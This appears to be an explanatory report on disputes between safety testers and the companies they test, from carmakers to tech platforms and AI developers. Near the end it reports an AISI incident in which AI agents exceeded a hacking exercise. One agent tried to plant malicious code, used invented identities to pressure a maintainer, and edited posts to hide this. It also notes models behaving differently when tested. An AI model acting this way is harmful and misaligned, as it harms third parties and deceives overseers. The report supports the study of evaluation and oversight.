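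Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The Department of Justice said the company had misled the EPA and its customers and destroyed documents. The cheating involved nearly 600,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, and the Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion.

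### Tests that are repeatable but hard to predict

Carmakers can challenge a loosely specified test, as NHTSA found with its crash-test dummy, but Volkswagen could cheat because it knew exactly what the laboratory test would involve. Private crash testers face the same problem, as do evaluators of AI models that behave differently when they detect a test.

An evaluator can do a good deal about both problems at once, because a test can be repeatable without being predictable. The Sixth Circuit asked for identical results when testers duplicate the conditions exactly. An evaluator can meet that requirement without announcing every detail beforehand, by calibrating its instruments and recording what it did so that anyone can repeat the test. The 1998 ruling for Chrysler restricts how much the evaluator can keep secret, since a company must be able to find out what its product has to withstand.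 A reasonable compromise is to publish the limits and the range of possible conditions, then choose the particular test without warning.

On September 25, 2015, days after Volkswagen's exposure, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks on carmakers, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. California warned every manufacturer the same day that it would start such tests immediately. By November 2, the new tests had found evidence of a defeat device in Volkswagen's larger diesel cars, according to a letter from CARB (2015) to the company.

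Less predictable tests make strict limits harder to enforce. The European Union began to require road tests for new car models in 2017. Each trip has to stay within published ranges of temperature, altitude and speed, but no two trips are identical. Partly to allow for this variation, the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. A margin that wide protects an honest carmaker from failing because of a cold day or a steep hill, but it also lets some dirtier cars pass.

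## Carmakers against private testers

NHTSA can order a recall, but Consumers Union, the nonprofit publisher of *Consumer Reports*, can only publish its findings. In 1988 it rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small SUV, "Not Acceptable" for rolling over too easily. Sales plummeted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*, and Suzuki stopped selling the Samurai in the United States in 1995. In 1996 Suzuki sued Consumers Union for $60 million.

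### How the Samurai came to tip

The fullest account of the tests is in the Ninth Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003). Consumers Union had reasons to worry about the Suzuki Samurai before formal testing began. Journalists had reported that the car was unstable, and a Samurai had rolled onto its side at 15 miles per hour while an employee was breaking it in on a snowy gravel road.

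On April 20, 1988, Consumers Union drove the Samurai and three competitors through a course it had used since 1973. The driver has to swerve left around an obstacle and straight back into the lane, as if avoiding a child who had run into the road. Two test drivers took the Samurai through 37 times without tipping it, and one of them rated it above the other three vehicles. A former employee later testified that the magazine's editorial director then said, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." David Pittle, the technical director, who was not a test driver, drove next. On his tenth run he steered wider than he needed to, and an onlooker shouted "yeah!" when two wheels left the ground.

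Consumers Union then redesigned the course to reproduce Pittle's mistake. Drivers now had to start turning 50 feet before the obstacle instead of 60, and the obstacle stood three feet further to the left. On April 26 one driver tipped the Samurai on his fifteenth run and another on his second. Outriggers, which work like a bicycle's training wheels, stopped it from rolling over. The Samurai tipped twice more on May 12, and none of the other vehicles tipped on the new course.

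### How good the test was

NHTSA criticised the test in September 1988, when it rejected a petition to investigate the Samurai. It objected that the results were not repeatable and depended on the driver, and thought that any light utility vehicle would probably roll over with the right driving. Britain's transport department also found the results unpredictable. Consumers Union replied that NHTSA had run no tests of its own and had relied on Suzuki's.

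NHTSA and Consumers Union also disagreed about crash records. NHTSA counted six fatal rollovers for every 100,000 Samurais on the road, against 19 for the Ford Bronco II. Consumers Union answered that the Samurai had rolled over in 64% of its single-vehicle accidents in 1986, more than double the average for SUVs. Both figures can be right, because a vehicle driven slowly or seldom may have few fatal rollovers even if it usually rolls over when it crashes. Consumers Union's figure is closer to what its test was meant to measure, but NHTSA's is a better indication of how dangerous the car was to own.

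A further weakness was that Consumers Union kept driving the Samurai until it tipped. The Samurai tipped in four of the 24 short-course runs that the Ninth Circuit describes. The Isuzu Trooper did not tip, but it apparently made only four runs. A vehicle with a one-in-six chance of tipping on each run would stay upright through four runs about 48% of the time, so the Trooper's result is weak evidence that it was steadier. This calculation is rough because the runs were not identical. Two Jeeps and a small Ford also stayed upright, which makes it less likely that the whole difference was luck.

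Pittle made matters worse at a press conference in June by calling the short course "benign", which he later conceded was inaccurate, and saying the other vehicles had got through it with a "yawn". The Trooper had hit cones on three of its four runs.

### Actual malice

Suzuki sued over later statements, not the original article. The main one was a caption in the magazine's January 1996 anniversary issue recalling the discovery that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns".

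In American law, a company that counts as a public figure must prove actual malice to win this kind of case, so showing that a tester was wrong is not enough. Actual malice means the publisher knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Despite the name, the company doesn't have to prove ill will, and ill will alone is not enough, though it can count as supporting evidence. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. Both sides accepted the actual malice rule for the appeal. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the rule covers criticism of products, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains, so another company could still argue for one that is easier to meet.

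The rule protects testers who make honest mistakes, but it also gives companies a reason to accuse them of lying. Suzuki had reasonable objections to the test method, but it could only win in court by using them as evidence of fraud.

In May 2000, according to The Auto Channel (2002), Judge Alicemarie Stotler granted Consumers Union summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The Ninth Circuit reversed her decision by two votes to one in June 2002. Judge Tashima took no view on who should win, but explained that a court at this stage has to read the evidence in Suzuki's favour. Read that way, the change of course, the repeated runs and the cheering could persuade a jury that Consumers Union had rigged the test. Consumers Union also had a possible motive, since it had borrowed heavily for a new headquarters and later used the Samurai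 story to raise funds. Tashima added that it had never answered the criticism about drivers.

Eleven judges dissented in May 2003 when the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case. Writing for them, Alex Kozinski pointed out that the article had told readers about the change of course and the inexperienced driver. He argued that the old course may have been too gentle to reveal the fault, since it had not tipped any of the 500 or so vehicles tested before, and that a good researcher would then try a harder one. He thought Suzuki should have paid an independent body to run a better test.

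Kozinski seems right to reject the accusation of fraud, because a tester who meant to deceive readers would probably not have described the change in print. But disclosing a method doesn't fix its flaws, and the passages he quoted omit the number of runs each vehicle made.

### Eight years of litigation

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2003, so Consumers Union faced a jury trial. The two sides settled in July 2004. *Suzuki and Consumers Union Agree to Settle Lawsuit* (The Auto Channel, 2004) reproduces their joint statement, in which each side kept its own view of the test. Consumers Union clarified that "easily" referred only to the severe turns on its short course, not to routine driving. Suzuki received no money, and Consumers Union did not retract anything.

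Suzuki and Consumers Union both claimed a limited victory. Richard Samp, whose Washington Legal Foundation had supported Suzuki, told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that people who sue for libel often want a statement that clears their name more than they want money. Consumers Union kept its rating, but by September 1999 it had reportedly spent more than $10 million defending itself against Suzuki and against Isuzu, which had brought a similar suit over the Trooper. The two carmakers had spent more than $25 million. Consumers Union won the Isuzu case before a jury in April 2000, according to *This Day In History*. Few nonprofits could afford such a defense, so a company that would probably lose at trial can still frighten a small tester into softening a finding.

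### What a fixed protocol would have prevented

If Consumers Union had fixed a protocol, or written test plan, in advance, it would have specified the course, drivers, speeds, number of runs for each vehicle and what counted as failure. The Samurai would have passed on the old course with the regular drivers. Pittle's tip would then have been a good reason to plan a second test, with a new protocol for the shorter course. Consumers Union could have sent every vehicle through it equally often and published the count.

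Fixing the number of runs in advance would have taken little extra time, and Suzuki could hardly have argued that the testers kept going until they got the result they wanted. The onlookers' cheers would also have mattered much less, because what anyone hoped to see would not have affected the number of runs.

Consumers Union needed instruments to record the steering, or a machine to steer, because a protocol would not have removed the driver's influence. In 2000 Congress ordered NHTSA to develop a driving test for rollovers. NHTSA considered Consumers Union's manoeuvre but chose others with fewer steering movements, and by 2004 it was using robotic controllers. It had also noticed that a course tuned to one vehicle may not be the hardest for another. Consumers Union had modelled its short course on an incident in which the Samurai tipped, so even a strict protocol might have been unfair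 to Suzuki unless the course was based on evidence about real emergencies.

### Euro NCAP and the impossible fourth star

Carmakers in Europe attacked a private tester for being too severe. Euro NCAP, which crashes new cars and awards them stars, published its first results in February 1997, when the top score for protecting adults inside the car was four stars. Of seven small cars, the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three, four others earned two and the Rover 100 earned one, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Leading manufacturers said no car could earn four. They claimed they would have to build cars like battering rams, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017).

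The carmakers' claim that no car could earn four stars had some basis in February, when none of the seven tested had done so. Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so, according to Euro NCAP (1997). This result from a rival carmaker answered the objection more convincingly than any tester could have. When Euro NCAP awarded a fifth star to the Renault Laguna in 2001, critics suggested that small cars could never match it, but the Renault Modus did so in 2004. Fiat's chief executive praised Euro NCAP at its tenth anniversary, according to the European Commission. The Commission also reports that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating.

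Carmakers did much less to protect pedestrians. The Commission called their response to the pedestrian tests very poor and expected it to improve only when legislation came into force. Buyers presumably care more about their own safety than the safety of people they might hit, so a tester who can only influence buyers has little power over dangers to everyone else. This matters for AI because a cyberattack carried out with a model would mostly harm people who had never paid for the model.

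Sixteen public and private organisations support Euro NCAP, including governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurance bodies (van Ratingen, 2025, *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment*). Each member pays for at least one test a year, and manufacturers often pay to have their own cars rated (Euro NCAP, *Car safety testing*).

A tester that takes money from carmakers can be accused of bias, and Euro NCAP's rules limit sponsors' influence. Its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, lets Euro NCAP decide how to obtain the test cars, whoever pays. A manufacturer that sponsors a new model must allow the result to be published within six months of the first deliveries. If the car is still unrated by then, a Euro NCAP member can take over the sponsorship. The earlier *Vehicle Selection, Specification,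 Testing and Retesting (VSSTR) Protocol* (2017) allowed only three months.

Fixed protocols can be gamed, as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests had shown in an extreme form. Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, told Smy, in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, that engineers paid to deliver five stars will design for exactly the tests that earn them. In 2025, 98% of the models tested earned at least four stars, according to Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* (2026). Cars have become much safer, but buyers learn little from a test that nearly every model passes. Euro NCAP is therefore starting to publish ranges of speeds and configurations and to test at any point it chooses within them.

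### Insurers as paymasters

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tests cars in the United States. Three insurance associations founded it in 1959 to support other people's safety work, and it became an independent research organisation about a decade later, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. More than 100 insurers now fund it, and they account for 94% of the country's private car liability premiums, according to IIHS's *Membership*.

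Insurers pay when their customers crash, so they gain from safer cars and have no obvious reason to favour one carmaker. Their interest does not match the public's exactly, since they can pass some losses on in higher premiums and also care about the cost of repairing bumpers. In 1992 the institute reported that the Samurai rolled over less often than many other SUVs, and Suzuki later used that finding against Consumers Union. A sister organisation publishes insurance losses by make and model, so the institute can compare its tests with what happens on the road, which Suzuki had faulted Consumers Union for never doing.

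Subscribers fund Consumers Union, so no carmaker can cut its budget. But a magazine may gain from an alarming story, and the Ninth Circuit allowed Suzuki to use this as evidence of motive. Consumers Union said its press conference had reduced sales of the magazine. Euro NCAP is hard to accuse of serving any one interest because its members include governments, clubs and others, though it depends more on carmakers' money than the other two testers do. Insurers probably offer the best combination of funding and incentives, which is why some people want them to play a similar part in AI. The arrangement works for cars because insurers already pay for millions of crashes and know what they cost.

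### Buying the product

Subscribers, governments and insurers can pay for tests that a carmaker does not want, because a tester can buy the car from a dealer without the maker's consent. The maker can still hinder Euro NCAP, which waits for the maker's approval documents before it starts testing and relies on the maker's data for parts of its assessment. But if a Euro NCAP member sponsored the test and the maker withholds the data, the car scores zero on the parts that need it.

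An AI evaluator cannot buy an unreleased model. Euro NCAP faces a milder version of this problem when it tests cars that have not yet reached dealers. It may visit the factory and pick cars at random, or choose them from a list the manufacturer supplies, according to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*. A dishonest manufacturer could specially prepare the listed cars, but the model will soon be on sale, and anyone can then buy one and compare it with the tested car. If Euro NCAP suspects a test car contains prototype parts, it repeats the test and refuses to choose from a list for that company's next two models.

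Euro NCAP tests only approved cars from series production. An AI developer may use a model internally for months or never sell it, and in that case no outsider can check afterwards whether the evaluator tested the same model the company was using.

Buying the product also protects a tester in court. Consumers Union tested the Samurai without an agreement with Suzuki, so Suzuki had no contract to sue under and had to allege actual malice. If an AI evaluator signs a contract on confidentiality or publication, the developer could sue for breach even if the report is entirely true.

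## Technology companies against safety regulators and outside researchers

The owner of an online platform can shut out researchers because the platform runs on the owner's servers, whereas anyone can buy a car and crash-test it. Technology companies also sell things that earlier lawmakers did not foresee, so they can often argue that a regulator's powers do not apply to them. Uber made that argument in December 2016, when it put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit.

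### Uber and the meaning of "autonomous"

California required a permit to test any vehicle that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. Uber's cars had an employee behind the wheel who watched the road and took over when necessary. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous because they needed constant monitoring. The company kept driving them after the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it to stop, according to Reuters' *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016).

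The wording partly supported Uber, since its cars could not yet drive safely without a monitor. But California's testing rules at the time required a driver in every test car. If having a watchful driver excluded a car from the definition, the permit would have covered almost none of the cars it was meant for. Alphabet and Tesla already had permits, which cost only $150, according to ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco*. Permit holders also had to report crashes and how often drivers took over from the software, which was probably a greater burden than the fee.

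The DMV stopped Uber's tests without having to win this argument in court. A week after the launch, it revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, saying it had issued them improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles, and invited Uber to apply for a permit, according to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016). Kokalitcheva's *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco* (2016) reported that Uber stopped the tests and said it was looking for somewhere else to use the cars. KQED called this a rare retreat for a company known for expanding regardless of local rules.

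Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which required no special permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them. It got a California permit in March 2017, giving up its legal argument within three months. Moving the cars to another state had spared it most of the consequences of losing in California.

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests eight days after the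 crash.

Arizona had no routine reports that might have shown it how Uber ran its tests, and it acted only after Herzberg had died. This does not show that Uber's move caused her death, because California did not inspect the software either, and an inattentive driver could have hit someone in San Francisco.

### Amazon and the meaning of "distributor"

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to recall a dangerous household product. In July 2021 it began a case against Amazon over children's sleepwear that failed flammability standards, faulty carbon monoxide detectors and hair dryers without protection against electrocution. Other businesses had sold these products through Fulfillment by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stores, packs and ships goods for a fee. In July 2024, according to CPSC, the commission unanimously decided that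 Amazon was a distributor of more than 400,000 of these products.

Amazon sued the commission in March 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) relies on an exemption for logistics companies, which the law defines as those that "solely" receive, hold or transport products they do not own. Amazon never owned the goods, and the sellers set the prices. Amazon pointed out that the commission's acting chairman had admitted in 2021 that the law was "not perfectly clear" on the question. It also complained that the commission had pursued one company when it could have written a rule for all online marketplaces.

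The commission based its answer on the word "solely". It found that Amazon also handled payments, customer service, returns and refunds, and so had "extensive control" over the products, according to Consumer Reports. This seems the better reading, because those services go beyond storing and delivering parcels. Amazon's complaint about being singled out is reasonable and supports writing a general rule as well, but it hardly justifies leaving hazardous products without a company responsible for recalling them.

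Amazon had a stronger case about the remedy. By May 2022, it had stopped the sales and had warned and refunded all 376,009 buyers. According to CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies for Products*, the commission's final order of January 2025 required new notices and a full refund for anyone who proved they had destroyed or disposed of the product. The commission wanted to give people a reason to get rid of the products, since someone who already has a refund may well keep using a faulty carbon monoxide detector. But a second full refund is an expensive way to do that, and Amazon could fairly ask for evidence that it would work.

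Amazon also attacked the commission's design. The law let the president dismiss commissioners only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, which Amazon said unconstitutionally limited his control over them. It added that the commissioners acted as "judge, jury, and prosecutor", because they had voted to bring the case and then decided it. Neither objection was specific to hair dryers, and a company could have raised both against many other federal agencies.

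Amazon and the Consumer Product Safety Commission began discussing a settlement in December 2025, according to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026). On November 24, 2026, Judge Lydia Griggsby ruled for the commission and dismissed Amazon's complaint. Cedar News' *Amazon Fails to Shut Down Product Safety Agency’s Recall Order* (2026) reports that she entered the order under seal, so her reasons may not be public. Amazon said it was reviewing its options and had already carried out many of the remedies, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

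Amazon lost, but the dispute took more than five years. Consumer Reports' *Amazon refuses to take legal responsibility for consumer safety* criticised the company for continuing to fight. The delay probably did little harm to buyers whom Amazon had already warned and refunded. It mattered more for other dangerous goods, because meanwhile nobody could be sure who had to recall them.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* did to independent commissions

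While Amazon's case was pending, the Supreme Court settled the argument about dismissal in a different case. In March 2025 President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without accusing her of misconduct. On June 29, 2026 the court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it created many other independent agencies.

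According to DLA Piper (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, he must be able to remove the people who use it for him. Otherwise officials could bring cases and impose penalties without answering to anyone the public had elected. Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work, Roberts wrote, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. He also distinguished the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as not necessarily holding executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

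The product safety commission has no such exemption. Trump fired its three Democratic members in May 2025, and by March 2026 it had only one member. That month it dropped a long-running attempt to make Leachco recall an infant lounger, without deciding whether the product was dangerous, according to Mondaq. The commission may have had good reasons, but five members from both parties would have had to debate them.

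Amazon's objection to the limits on dismissal was therefore largely right, though it did not win the case. The Supreme Court had held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that such a limit does not by itself cancel an agency's decisions, and that a challenger has to show the limit caused it harm. Amazon would have found that difficult because Peter Feldman, whom Trump had made acting chairman, defended the recall order in court. Feldman called the ruling "an important victory for American consumers", according to CPSC.

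An American law can still give a safety agency fixed terms, expert members and a duty to publish, but it can no longer reliably protect the agency's leaders from dismissal if they can order recalls or impose fines. Without that protection, a commission is easier to challenge politically, because a company that dislikes its decisions may need to persuade only the president. A body that only advises Congress might keep the protection, but it would have no power over firms. The accountability Roberts describes is likely to be weak in practice, because voters rarely choose a president for how he treats product safety officials, though Roberts's concern about accountability is serious.

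### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University launched the Ad Observatory to study political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they had seen them. The researchers used this data to check Facebook's public archive of political adverts and found that it was incomplete.

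In October 2020, Facebook told researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory to stop collecting data through their browser extension, Ad Observer. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to the data feed for its Ad Library and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking how posts spread. Facebook said that the extension broke its ban on automated data collection and gathered information about people who had not agreed to take part. It also cited its duties under its $5 billion privacy settlement with the FTC in 2019.

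Facebook had good reason to be careful about academics who used software to gather data. An academic's personality quiz had collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and the data had gone to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But Edelson and McCoy said that the people who had not agreed to their extension's data collection were advertisers, whose adverts were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

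The FTC rejected Facebook's legal justification two days after the cut-off became public. Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He did not order the company to restore the accounts, and nothing in the settlement required it to. Facebook's restriction succeeded without a lawsuit, even though its stated reason was wrong.

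Facebook did offer researchers its own data, but this was a poor substitute. In September 2021 it admitted that a dataset it had supplied to other academics left out about half of its American users, after an Italian researcher noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. The New York researchers could check Facebook's data against the volunteers' copies, but researchers who had only the company's data had to rely on discrepancies like this one to find errors.

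### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X, formerly Twitter, went further and sued a critic in July 2023. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform. One of them estimated that February that ten accounts reinstated by Elon Musk, X's owner, would earn the company up to $19 million a year from advertising. X claimed that at least eight companies had paused their advertising after seeing CCDH's work, and that X had lost at least tens of millions of dollars.

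According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024), X complained about two ways CCDH collected data. CCDH had scraped tweets (copied them with an automated tool), although the terms it accepted when it opened an account banned this. X also alleged that CCDH had borrowed another nonprofit's login to Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media under a licence from X. X accused CCDH of choosing its data selectively but did not sue for defamation, which would have required X to prove that the reports were false.

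Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He thought X wanted "to have it both ways" by seeking damages for its reputation without having to plead defamation, according to Courthouse News. He also applied California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants end a suit early if it targets their speech on public issues and has little prospect of success. (SLAPP stands for strategic lawsuit against public participation.)

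X's complaint about the shared login had some merit. A company that licenses data has a legitimate interest in knowing who uses it, and researchers who accuse others of bad conduct ought to keep to their own agreements. But concern about data security would explain only why X wanted the login closed, not why it sought lost advertising revenue, because the advertisers had presumably left over what CCDH reported, regardless of how it had obtained the data.

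X appealed. EFF (2024), a digital rights group, and several allies argued that California law voids contract terms that chill speech on matters of public interest, and that journalists and researchers need to scrape data. At oral argument, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The Ninth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December 2026, more than three years after X sued.

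Breyer's ruling may not help an AI evaluator much. CCDH had only accepted X's standard terms for all users, whereas an evaluator usually negotiates its confidentiality agreement with the developer and knows what it has promised. A company can also strengthen its contract after losing. In late 2024 X changed its terms to charge anyone who views or collects more than a million posts in a day $15,000 per million, so that it might not have to prove its losses in a future case.

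Even a weak suit is expensive to defend. X pursued Media Matters, another critic of its advertising business, for 15 months in several courts before the group tried to bring the cases together in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). Media Matters laid off staff in 2024, and its president blamed the legal fight. Anti-SLAPP laws reduce this cost only if the judge applies them early. In October 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion cannot appeal immediately (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Such a defendant may now have to pay for the rest of the case before a higher court can correct a wrong ruling.

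### Audits that platforms have to buy

The European Union's Digital Services Act took effect for the largest platforms in 2023. Article 37 requires any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions, and it may not try to influence the result.

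Article 37 also has rules on independence. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the following 12. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. But the platform still chooses the auditor, so an accounting firm that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

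Each auditor gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or to explain why it will not and what it will do instead. It then has to publish the audit and its reply, so the public can see a negative opinion even if the platform disputes it. The platform may leave confidential information out of the public version, but the regulators receive the full text.

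The first audits came out in late 2024. Many of the opinions were negative, but a single failed obligation is enough to make the whole opinion negative. Platforms promised to correct many of the faults and disputed others, sometimes arguing that the auditor had read a duty more strictly than the Act required. That objection can be fair, because the Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks without defining what would count. For the same reason, an auditor and a platform can argue about the standard indefinitely unless a regulator or court settles it.

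### The fine on X

The Act also deals with the kind of exclusion the New York researchers suffered. Article 40 requires large platforms to give qualified researchers access to data that is already public. To get non-public data, researchers apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if the request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it must propose another way to provide the data. Under this procedure, the regulator, not Facebook, would have ruled on Facebook's privacy objection.

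On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. It was the first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and that its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. X had relied on a similar scraping ban when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and its inadequate archive of adverts.

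X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. It can argue that the Act does not entitle researchers to scrape, or that the Commission treated it unfairly, and a court ought to decide these questions. But the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, so researchers had already waited two years for the decision, and studies of an election or a riot lose much of their value in that time.

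American officials attacked the fine as censorship. Later in December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act. Ahmed lived in the United States, and Breyer's ruling, which had protected CCDH from X's claim for damages, gave him no protection from the government.

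## AI developers and government evaluators

The European Commission could fine X for shutting out researchers because the Digital Services Act gave it that power. Most government evaluators of AI models have no comparable power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test only what companies agree to show them, so a developer that dislikes a test can decline it without going to court. The EU AI Office, however, has been able to require developers to allow testing since August 2026.

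| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and impose fines |
| Access | Voluntary agreements, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Voluntary agreements with five developers | A legal right to access, which can include source code |
| Funding | UK government, starting with £100 million in 2023 | Congress, which allowed up to $10 million in 2024 | EU budget |
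| Publication | Publishes results on named models | Has published some evaluations, including assessments of DeepSeek's models from September 2025 onwards | No duty to publish evaluations |

### Early disputes in Britain

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should test new models before release, but did not commit to specific models or dates. Five months later, Politico reported that most had still not provided a model for such testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

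Some of the difficulty was real, because testing takes time. In its first year, the AI Security Institute estimated that even its quickest, mostly automated checks took one to two weeks, including quality control, and its deepest tests took several weeks. A company that holds back a finished model for a month may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Testers can start earlier on an unfinished version, but the developer can then object that the results apply to a model it never released.

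Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, objected to separate testing in each country, telling Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His objection has merit, because every extra copy of an unreleased model is another chance for someone to steal it, and a second government learns little by repeating the first one's test. Both are reasons for governments to share the work, which they soon did. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An international network of such institutes has since run joint exercises on AI agents. Singapore led the exercises on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

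Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how little its voluntary commitments required. In May 2024 Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which ask companies to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help to assess their models' risks. It released the model on March 25, 2025, then published a short safety document about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the commitments. Google told Time that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after the release, but said it was keeping its commitments.

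Google read the text on government testing correctly, because "if at all" allows a company to involve nobody. Its delay in publishing safety information is harder to defend. Google had labelled the March version experimental, but the public could already use it and was exposed to whatever risks it carried.

### The access AISI has now

The institute still gets models under voluntary agreements with the major labs, but it can now do much more with them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes attacks by OpenAI's models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

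A developer could fairly point out that customers get these models with the safeguards on, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI disclosed all of this. OpenAI also had little reason to dispute the result, because it had already given both models its highest rating for cyber risk. A report that contradicted OpenAI's own rating shortly before a launch would be a harder test of the arrangement.

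### The incident in AISI's own tests

In July 2026, AISI itself made the kind of mistake it is meant to catch. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

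AISI had given the agents open internet access and had not told them what was off limits. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the exercise only by going outside it. Nobody was monitoring the agents live, and the institute's general security system raised the alarm on July 28, three days after the behaviour began. AISI conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

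Anthropic could reasonably have challenged the evaluation's method. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. The faulty prompts may also have pushed agents towards extreme measures, though they cannot explain every case, since some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

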